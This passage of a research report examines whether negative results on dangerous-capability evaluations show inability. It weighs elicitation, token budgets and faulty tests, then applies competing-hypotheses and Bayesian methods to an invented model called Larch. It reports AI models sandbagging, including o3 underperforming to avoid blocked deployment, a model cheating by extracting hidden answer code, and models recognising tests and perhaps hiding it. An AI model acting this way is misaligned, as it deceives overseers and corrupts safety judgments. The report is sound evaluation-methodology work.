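Here *y*(cap) is the percentage of tasks that the model solves within the full token budget, and *y*(cap/2) is the percentage it solves within half of it. If the score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling of the budget, the slope is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. While the slope is steep, the score is plainly not an upper bound on what the model can do.

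AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could have accurately reported that all models failed.

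A fixed token budget limits a model most on the longest tasks, because the number of tokens it needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Long, complex attacks are probably among the most harmful, so a test with a small budget misses the capabilities that matter most.

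A larger token budget sometimes makes little difference. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models solved almost no additional tasks when their budgets doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. But a doubling is small compared with the twentyfold increase that AISI tested. Newer models also generally make better use of large budgets, so testers can't assume that a budget large enough for one model will be large enough for its successor.

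McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback on whether the model's answers were right and 25 points with it. Whether testers should provide this feedback depends on the threat model. Someone breaking into a server can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone growing a virus may have to wait days to find out.

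AISI now tests models at several token budgets to find the point at which more tokens stop helping. That point may depend more on the test than on the model. On its simulated networks, AISI found that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version levelled off on the 32-step attack within the same budget, but they warn that weak gains are a property of their method and that other scaffolds might do better. A budget that is realistic today may also be too small in a year, because token prices keep falling.

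### Refusals

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, scored zero on a set of long-answer biology questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, then rewarded a version of the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. After further training on biology, this version scored higher than human experts on the same questions, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat the original zero as evidence of inability.

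Developers usually deal with refusals by giving testers a version of the model without refusal training. This removes open refusals, which are easy to see, but the model might still give deliberately weak answers. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training a model out of explicit refusals could teach it to underperform less visibly. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the test measured the model's full ability.

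### Faulty tests and cheating

A test sometimes records a failure when the model has succeeded. When METR compared scaffolds, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In Starace's study, a software fault stopped many runs before they finished. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the scaffold effect for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks was 14 points, half of what it was when they were left out.

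Testers find such faults by reading transcripts, the records of what the model did. METR looked for tasks on which one scaffold did much worse than another and read the transcripts from those tasks by hand. This is efficient, but it would probably miss a fault that affected both scaffolds equally. Goemans and colleagues want developers to document how they elicited the model's capabilities and to have independent reviewers examine the transcripts. But reviewers can rarely read every transcript, and a developer pleased with a low score has little incentive to look for reasons it should be higher.

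A faulty test can also give a model credit that it didn't earn. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a 50% success rate. It detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

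| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring what the model has demonstrated, because finding the answer in the source code doesn't show whether the model could have worked it out. But a developer that cited 11.3 hours as the most the model can do would be treating missing evidence as evidence of inability. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this mistake but left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

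METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment is reasonable, but it assumes that the model is typical, which is one of the things a test should check.

Testers can close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. They can also reword the instructions, since METR believes wording affects how often models cheat. Each repair deals only with cheating that someone noticed. For cybersecurity, testers should also examine the cheating itself as evidence, because a model that finds and exploits a bug in its test has shown some of the skill an attacker needs.

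### Improvements after release

Naptime's scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software without changing the model at all. Users can make similar improvements after a release.

The usual response is to leave a safety margin, forecast how much of it later improvements will use up, and test again before it runs out. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the trend in capabilities six months ahead to allow for further development, though it could not rule out a break in the trend. Such forecasts also depend on how many tokens testers allow per task when they measure the trend. AISI found that time horizons on cyber tasks had grown about 60% faster over the past year when it measured them with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A developer that forecast from the tests with the lower limit would overestimate how long its margin would last.

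Fine-tuning before release can show testers some of what users might later achieve, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that fine-tuning doesn't reveal the gains from new tools, new scaffolds or very large training runs. Repeated testing helps only if the developer can still restrict the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

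### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Better prompts, larger budgets and working software help a model that is trying to succeed, but they may do nothing for one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well researchers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. Another team had 160 hours to identify those models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal workings. It classified only one model correctly, missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

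Training worked much better, and all of the sandbagging models returned to full performance after researchers trained them on a single correct example of the test task. The same training sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This uncertainty hardly matters for a claim that a model can't do something, because testers need to know what the model can do after the training, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

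It is uncertain how widely this remedy works. Taylor and colleagues caution that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform than in models that sandbag without such training. Their tests had clear right answers, and training on other kinds of task did not restore performance, so testers need a correct example of a task very similar to the test. Goemans and colleagues add that fine-tuning can fail if the examples are not good enough or if the model doesn't generalise from them.

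A model is more likely to sandbag successfully if it can recognise a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes an experimental training run, part of the development of its o3 model, that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. The model was given alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and the share in which it wrote that it might be undergoing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study, asks how far anyone can trust the remaining 80% of results if a model says in 20% of cases that it is being tested. The model may have recognised those tests too without saying so.

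The rise is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. On OpenAI's capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout the run. But those tests were difficult engineering tasks, and a set of questions about pathogens looks much more like a safety test. OpenAI also found that metagaming, its term for a broader habit of reasoning about graders and monitoring, increased on both kinds of test. In one alignment evaluation, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of the experimental run. Dangerous-capability evaluations can create the same incentive, because a developer may restrict a model that scores high.

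A model's statements about being tested are also an unreliable guide to what it will do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which such statements had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour, and another in which the ability to recognise a test varied independently of the ability to act on it. But in the experiments that Hobbhahn describes, removing or adding such reasoning did change how often models behaved covertly.

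Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models identify a given benchmark as a test, so that testers can find which benchmarks need work. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only make models' awareness of being tested less visible. In one of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after later training, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. Fine-tuning on correct examples seems the better protection for capability tests, since it can work even if the model knows it is being tested.

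### Whether evaluations can establish an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, and that more thorough testing won't change this as long as testers can only observe behaviour. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could let it pass a test it had failed, and a model might learn a missing skill from material in its prompt. They conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

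Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can measure a model's ceiling directly. But showing that a score could improve doesn't show that it is likely to improve much, and the evidence for large improvements varies by subject. Naptime, their main example, started from a 5% score obtained with almost no effort at elicitation. METR started with reasonable scaffolds and gained nothing by switching to specialised ones. But Starace's 28-point effect and the rising curves on cyber tasks come from recent models. Their argument is therefore strong for long cyberattacks and much weaker for tasks like the medical questions, on which models stopped improving well within the usual budget. They also give no example of a skill that a model picked up from its prompt and that made it dangerous.

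A claim about misuse doesn't have to meet the standard in Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion. It has to cover only what attackers could get out of the model, not everything the model could ever do. They accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that testers might achieve this by using versions without safety training or by fine-tuning the model to be dangerous. But they doubt that current evaluations are good enough.

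Wallace and colleagues tried to meet this standard for gpt-oss. They took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss using OpenAI's best training methods, a web browser and specially collected biology data. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and lower on all the others. Combining the answers from many runs did not raise its scores on the two biology tests where they tried this. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity "even with robust fine-tuning" (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

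This is a much better argument than one based on an ordinary low score, because the testers reported how hard they tried and which attacker they were trying to match. It still has weak points. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it probably underestimated gpt-oss as well. A government could spend far more than the imagined attacker. And because people can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, methods that only OpenAI had in August 2025 may become widely available while the model is still in use.

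Alder Labs could make a stronger case for Larch, which users can reach only online. The lab's claim covers attackers who spend up to $1,000 on model use and can't retrain Larch. In its trial, the lab could give some participants $10,000 of use and a version of Larch fine-tuned on network attacks. It could give others the original, in case the fine-tuning had damaged the model. If uplift stayed below 10 points for both groups, ordinary users would be unlikely to do better within six months. That limit would no longer hold if somebody stole the model and trained it further, so the argument would also depend on the lab's security.

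Testers can't gain the same kind of advantage over an AI system that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a system might use abilities that no human tester had elicited. Fine-tuning reduces this risk for tasks that people can demonstrate, but for abilities beyond those of any human expert, testers would have no correct examples to train on.

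## Analysis of competing hypotheses applied to a negative result

Poor elicitation, sandbagging and faulty tests can all produce the same low score as a real lack of ability. A developer that wants to claim inability has to argue that none of them explains the score. It can do this by listing the possible explanations, looking for evidence that contradicts each one, and keeping whatever remains. The logic is valid, because if one of the listed explanations must be true and all but one are false, the remaining one is true. But the conclusion may be wrong if the list leaves out the true explanation, or if the evidence against a rejected explanation is mistaken.

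Elimination suits negative results because testers can't confirm inability directly, but they can check, for example, whether the practice network was working.

### Heuer's method

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to help intelligence analysts with difficult problems, and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and stop without noticing that most of that evidence fits other explanations too.

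The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method with eight steps. First, analysts with different backgrounds list every hypothesis they can think of, however remote, without judging any of them yet. They then list the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. In the third step, they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work along one row at a time, marking that item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.

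The analyst works along each row to judge how diagnostic that item is, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. Heuer's example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. He also uses invented evidence to fill in a matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, since he might not do what he says. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

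In the fourth step, the analysts reword or add hypotheses and delete evidence that doesn't help distinguish between them. They then work down the columns, trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is usually the most likely. Evidence in favour matters much less, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis. In the sixth step, the analysts recheck the few pieces of evidence that decide the outcome. They finish by reporting how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the most likely one, and by naming future observations that would change their minds.

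Heuer also warns against rejecting a hypothesis merely because nobody has found evidence for it. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and India then tested them. On Heuer's advice, the agencies would have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India were hiding its preparations. The same question applies when a developer reports no evidence of sandbagging. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a team with 160 hours to find sandbagging models mostly failed, so a developer that finds no evidence after a shorter search has learned little.

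### A matrix for Larch

No published work appears to apply ACH to a dangerous-capability evaluation. *Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026) applies a version of it to cyberattacks, but with a language model helping with the analysis rather than being analyzed. The matrix below is therefore an illustration with invented results.

Suppose Alder Labs runs Larch alone on the simulated 30-machine network, and Larch fails to take over the account server in all 60 attempts. The lab considers five explanations:

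- Inability: Larch could not take over a similar real network with any prompt, tool or budget that an attacker might plausibly use.
- Poor elicitation: Larch could do it, but only with better prompts and tools or a larger budget than the testers gave it.
- Holding back: Larch could do it but deliberately underperformed.
- Broken environment: Larch could do it, but a fault in the network or the scoring software prevented or hid its success.
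- Harder proxy: Larch could take over real networks of this kind, but the simulated one is harder than they are.

Alder Labs then runs four follow-up tests. In the matrix, C means the evidence is consistent with the explanation and I means it is inconsistent.

| Evidence | Inability | Poor elicitation | Holding back | Broken environment | Harder proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch fails all 60 attempts | C | C | C | C | C |
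| Its transcripts contain no refusals and no sign of holding back | C | C | C | C | C |
| Its weaker predecessor also failed | C | C | C | C | C |
| A security professional completes the attack on the same network, and the software scores it correctly | C | C | C | I | C |
| Larch still fails with a better scaffold and ten times as many tokens | C | I | C | C | C |
| Larch still fails after fine-tuning on correct examples of similar attacks | C | I | I | C | C |
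| Larch, with its original setup, also fails on copies of three real company networks | C | C | C | I | I |
| Number of inconsistencies | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The low score, the clean transcripts and the predecessor's failure fit every explanation in the matrix. A developer could fill several pages of a safety case with evidence like this without making inability more likely relative to the other explanations. The low score does count against the possibility, not included in the matrix, that Larch has the capability and the test was good enough to reveal it.

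The follow-up tests do separate the explanations. For each pair, these are the tests whose results should differ depending on which explanation is true:

| | Poor elicitation | Holding back | Broken environment | Harder proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Better setup, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Professional, real networks | Real networks |
| Poor elicitation | | Better setup | All four tests | Better setup, fine-tuning, real networks |
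| Holding back | | | Professional, fine-tuning, real networks | Fine-tuning, real networks |
| Broken environment | | | | Professional |

Each of the four tests separates at least one pair of explanations that no other test separates, so Alder Labs needs all four to identify the correct explanation. It needs only fine-tuning and the copied networks to decide whether the inability claim is true, because together they separate inability from every rival explanation. The other two tests would help the lab work out what to repair.

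Heuer's sixth step shows that the argument is weakest in ruling out that Larch was holding back, because the only evidence against this is that Larch still failed after fine-tuning. If the training examples were poor, nothing in the matrix counts against holding back. Alder Labs could test the fine-tuning by training a second copy of Larch to underperform on a task it can do, then seeing whether the same kind of fine-tuning restores its performance.

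Controls like this are less common than they should be. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute complained in a report that many tests for scheming rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions.

### Explanations that act together

The matrix assumes that only one explanation is true, but Larch might have been poorly elicited on a network that was also too hard. Larch would then fail both with a better scaffold on the hard network and with the original scaffold on copies of real networks, and the matrix would count each failure against an explanation that was partly right. The remedy is to add a test that combines all the repairs, in which a fine-tuned Larch with the better scaffold and larger budget attacks the copied networks.

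Causes do combine this way in language models. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson listed possible motives for models' actions and tested each one by changing the prompt or the documents. In one experiment, they asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding pitch. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to track ethnic minorities in Myanmar, and the model disclosed these concerns to investors in 65% of runs.

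Removing the ethical content from the files cut this rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several kinds of content together. Some causes had no visible effect until the stronger ones were gone, so a tester who changed one thing at a time would have wrongly dismissed them.

*Why did my model do that* also describes a dispute over evidence that is not diagnostic. OpenAI's o3 model underperformed less often the more explicitly it was told not to. This trend can't settle whether o3 underperformed because it wanted OpenAI to release it or because it was confused about what the user wanted, since both explanations fit the trend equally well.

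### Experiments on intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH widely before anyone had tested it much. Fifty analysts at a UK intelligence organisation took part in the best-documented experiment. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports how the analysts reasoned, and *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports how accurate they were. The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The other half could use any approach.

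The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he belonged to each tribe was 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

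| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guessing would have given an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. The difference in error between the groups was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 less error with ACH to 0.11 more, which rules out a large benefit on this task but does not establish that ACH did harm. The result therefore gives weaker support to Mandel and colleagues' conclusion that the analysts who worked without ACH performed better.

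The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as their training required, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence.

Other studies are less informative. FAS's *Rethinking intelligence analysis* describes a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, which found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. A 2008 study of 24 people, summarised by Dhami and colleagues, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students information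 either about ACH or about biases in general. The students then read about a criminal suspect and chose which 6 of 24 possible questions to ask. Both groups preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and their ratings of the suspect's guilt did not differ.

The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments. It concludes that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, though parts of the method might help. Mandel co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on his experiment.

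These results are a good reason not to trust the final count of inconsistencies, but they are less informative about whether a developer should draw up a matrix at all. The tribe task supplied all four hypotheses and all the evidence, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed or decide what evidence to collect next. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason to expect ACH to help with messier problems when it does not help with a simple one. That is fair for weighing evidence, but the larger danger with a low score is that the developer never considers a broken environment or an unusually hard proxy. Writing out the list of hypotheses should make that less likely.

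### What the count leaves out

Mandel and colleagues describe a later version of ACH in which analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but add up only the negative ratings. Suppose four items strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. That hypothesis scores −2 and ranks below one with almost no support and one mild inconsistency, which scores −1.

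The ranking can also depend on how readily an analyst gives the strongest rating. In another of their examples, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a score of −5. The first rates every item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so judges A more likely. The second rates each one as −1, for a total of −3, and judges B more likely. The third gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the hypotheses tie.

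Heuer recognized part of this problem. He called the count only a rough ranking and suggested that analysts could replace the marks with probabilities, but he gave little guidance on how to combine them. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, objects that he offers mental steps but no standard for when a conclusion is justified. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) similarly notes that ACH leaves analysts to judge, unaided, when to commit to a hypothesis.

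Mandel and colleagues also suspect that ACH misapplies Popper's idea of refutation, which concerned universal claims. Most hypotheses in intelligence concern particular events, and one piece of evidence rarely disproves them. This problem affects only some explanations of a negative result. One success would refute inability, but poor elicitation implies that a better method exists, and no number of failures can refute that, because the testers may not have found the method yet. Alder Labs' follow-up tests can make the rivals to inability less likely, but an "I" in the matrix should not be read as proof that an explanation is false.

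ACH also does not account for prior odds, meaning how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. In the tribe task, an analyst who combined the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would find the Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%. The correct figure is 8%, because the Acanda make up only 5% of the population.

### A Bayesian version of the matrix

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each explanation and replaces every C or I with the probability of seeing that result if the explanation were true. For explanation *Hᵢ* and results *E*₁ to *Eₙ*:

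$$P(H_i \mid E_1,\ldots,E_n) = \frac{P(H_i)\prod_j P(E_j \mid H_i, E_1,\ldots,E_{j-1})}{\sum_k P(H_k)\prod_j P(E_j \mid H_k, E_1,\ldots,E_{j-1})}$$

The numbers for Larch are again invented. They exclude the low score, the clean transcripts and the predecessor's failure, on the assumption that these are equally probable under all five explanations and so don't change the odds between them.

| | Inability | Poor elicitation | Holding back | Broken environment | Harder proxy |
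|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the follow-up tests | 50% | 25% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| The professional succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Larch fails with the better setup | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larch fails after fine-tuning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Larch fails on copies of real networks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the follow-up tests | 81% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% | 10% |

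Each probability takes the earlier results into account. For example, once the professional has succeeded, any remaining fault is probably in the software that passes commands from Larch to the network. Alder Labs would use the same software on the copied networks, so Larch could easily fail there for the same reason. That failure would therefore be only moderately strong evidence against a broken environment.

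Both versions rank inability first, but they order the other hypotheses differently. The count ranks poor elicitation below holding back, because poor elicitation has two inconsistencies and holding back has one. In the Bayesian version, the two results against poor elicitation multiply to 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), the same as the single result against holding back. The evidence therefore counts equally against both, and poor elicitation remains far more likely because it was far more likely to begin with.

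The Bayesian version also quantifies the remaining doubt. In the original matrix, the hypothesis that Larch lacks the capability looks secure because it has no inconsistencies, but the Bayesian version still gives about a 19% chance that Larch has the capability. Heuer pointed out that calling a hypothesis "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Suppose a much stronger model, whose output often includes suspicions that it is being tested, gets exactly the same results. Its developer might start with probabilities of 20% for inability, 30% for poor elicitation, 20% for holding back, 10% for a broken environment and 20% for a harder proxy. The probability of inability would then rise to only 52%. The ACH matrix would be the same for both models, even though the first probably lacks the capability and the second is almost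 as likely to have it as not.

A developer can pick whatever numbers give the answer it wants. The same is true of the marks in an ACH matrix, but numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Alder Labs could reduce the problem by having several people choose their numbers separately, before the follow-up tests. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaged them across all 50 analysts, which cut the error by 61%. Averaging as few as three analysts gave much of the benefit. Most of the reduction from averaging also occurred with random numbers, so it does not prove that the analysts' combined judgment was good. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the judgments came from real analysts.

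Neither version protects against leaving out the correct explanation. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which the standard detector registered a response from Claude Opus to a harmful plan only 12% of the time. The model had responded every time by openly flagging the plan in its report, but the detector was designed to detect secret actions. An analyst who considered only whether the model had missed the plan or chosen to ignore it would have eliminated one wrong explanation and accepted the other.

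A Bayesian can at least reserve some probability for explanations nobody has thought of yet. If Alder Labs sets aside 10%, and assumes that the missing explanation would predict the follow-up results as well as inability does, the final probability of inability falls from 81% to 69%. The probability of the missing explanation rises from 10% to 15%, because the follow-up results count against the listed rivals but not against it. Alder Labs can lower that figure only by working out what the explanation might be and testing for it.

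## Eliminative argumentation and the review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Analysis of competing hypotheses starts from one result and eliminates rival explanations of it. A mistake in any claim, piece of evidence or inference can make a safety case's conclusion wrong, so some safety engineers apply elimination to the argument itself. They look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the argument could be wrong, and try to remove them one at a time.

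### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguish three kinds of defeater in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a circumstance in which the evidence is sound but the claim doesn't follow from it.

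Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The table shows it next to the argument that Alder Labs' model, Larch, can't take over a company network because it failed all 60 attempts on a simulated one.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Larch has taken over a real network of the same kind |
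| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The scoring software recorded successes as failures |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety is a very young bird | The testers gave Larch a poor prompt |

Only a rebutting defeater makes the claim false. If Tweety is a bat, the argument fails but Tweety can still fly. Similarly, a poor prompt means that 60 failures are no longer a good reason to think Larch isn't dangerous, but it doesn't mean that Larch is dangerous. Most of the usual doubts about a negative result are undercutting defeaters, including weak elicitation, sandbagging and an unusually hard proxy task.

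Engineers then look for defeaters in their answers to the original doubts. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues, the claim is that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguity and logs with no user errors. But the experts might have reviewed an old design or done the review badly. The logs might be inaccurate or cover too few trials. The users or the conditions of use might have been unusual. The engineers eliminate the first four doubts and leave the two about users and conditions open.

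### Counting the doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein measure confidence in a claim by how many of its identified defeaters the engineers have eliminated. Eliminating *i* of *n* identified defeaters gives a confidence of *i*|*n*, so the keypad claim scores 4|6. They call this score a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that a general rule gains support from the variety of circumstances in which it holds.

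Their earlier report, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), explains that a score of 2|4 can't be simplified to 1|2 like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts instead of one. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the reasons to doubt a claim, not that the claim is false.

Repeating a test adds little to this kind of confidence. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about how often a system fails, another 15,000 add nothing. Repeating a capability test that uses a poor prompt also adds little.

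The Baconian score can differ greatly from an ordinary probability. Suppose a program has four blocks of code, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an obvious error. Before testing, there is a 99.6% chance that the program has no such error. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 99.9% and raises the Baconian score from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the score gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence. However, the score would still be 3|4 if the untested block had a 50% chance of containing an error, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to use the program.

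The score also depends on how the engineers divide up the argument. The same program has only two paths through its code, and the test covers one. An engineer who counts paths would score the evidence 1|2, while one who counts blocks would score it 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores and advise readers to focus on the doubts that remain.

Graydon (2016), in the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, argues that the problem is more fundamental. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who first formalised Baconian probability, ordered tests from most to least likely to expose a false hypothesis. Each test also included the conditions of all the tests before it. For example, to test whether bees could tell colours apart, the biologist Karl von Frisch varied the shape and smell of a food source to check that only colour was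 guiding them.

In Cohen's system, a hypothesis that passes three tests in such a series has more support than one that passes two, but nobody can say how much more. His scores are rankings, like finishing positions in a race, so adding or subtracting them is meaningless. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering but scored a whole argument by adding up its defeaters. Another group went further and converted the counts into a probability distribution.

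Graydon illustrates the problem with a software test report. One doubt, or defeater, is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software, and another is that a random memory fault altered the report while someone was writing it. Eliminating either one gives a score of 1|2, although the first is far more serious. Goodenough and colleagues had answered that developers wouldn't list trivial doubts to raise their scores, but Graydon points out that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters.

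The error could be serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose Alder Labs lists eleven doubts about Larch's failures and eliminates all of them except the doubt that Larch was holding back, for a score of 10|11. Another developer lists two doubts about its own model's failures. It eliminates the doubt that the model was holding back, but not the doubt that an appendix contains a typing error. The second argument is much stronger, even though its score is only 1|2.

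Graydon accepts that an imperfect count might still be useful, but he knew of no study that had tested whether its benefits outweighed the mistakes it could cause. His criticism doesn't apply to the list of doubts itself. He describes an approach he set out with Hawkins and colleagues, in which developers list the remaining doubts and argue that each is acceptable, without giving a score. Leaving out the score seems right, because it adds very little once readers can see from the list what might be wrong.

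### The standard in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, begins with a positive argument for the claim. Developers lay out their claims, arguments and evidence, justify each step from one to the next, and explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The argument is then tested with defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

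Goodenough and colleagues regard a successful test as "by itself, meaningless" until someone says which doubt it removes. Assurance 2.0 instead compares how likely the result is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false, as Bayesian methods do. The difference has little practical effect for negative results, because a low score that dangerous and harmless models would get equally often neither supports the claim that a model is safe nor removes any doubt about it.

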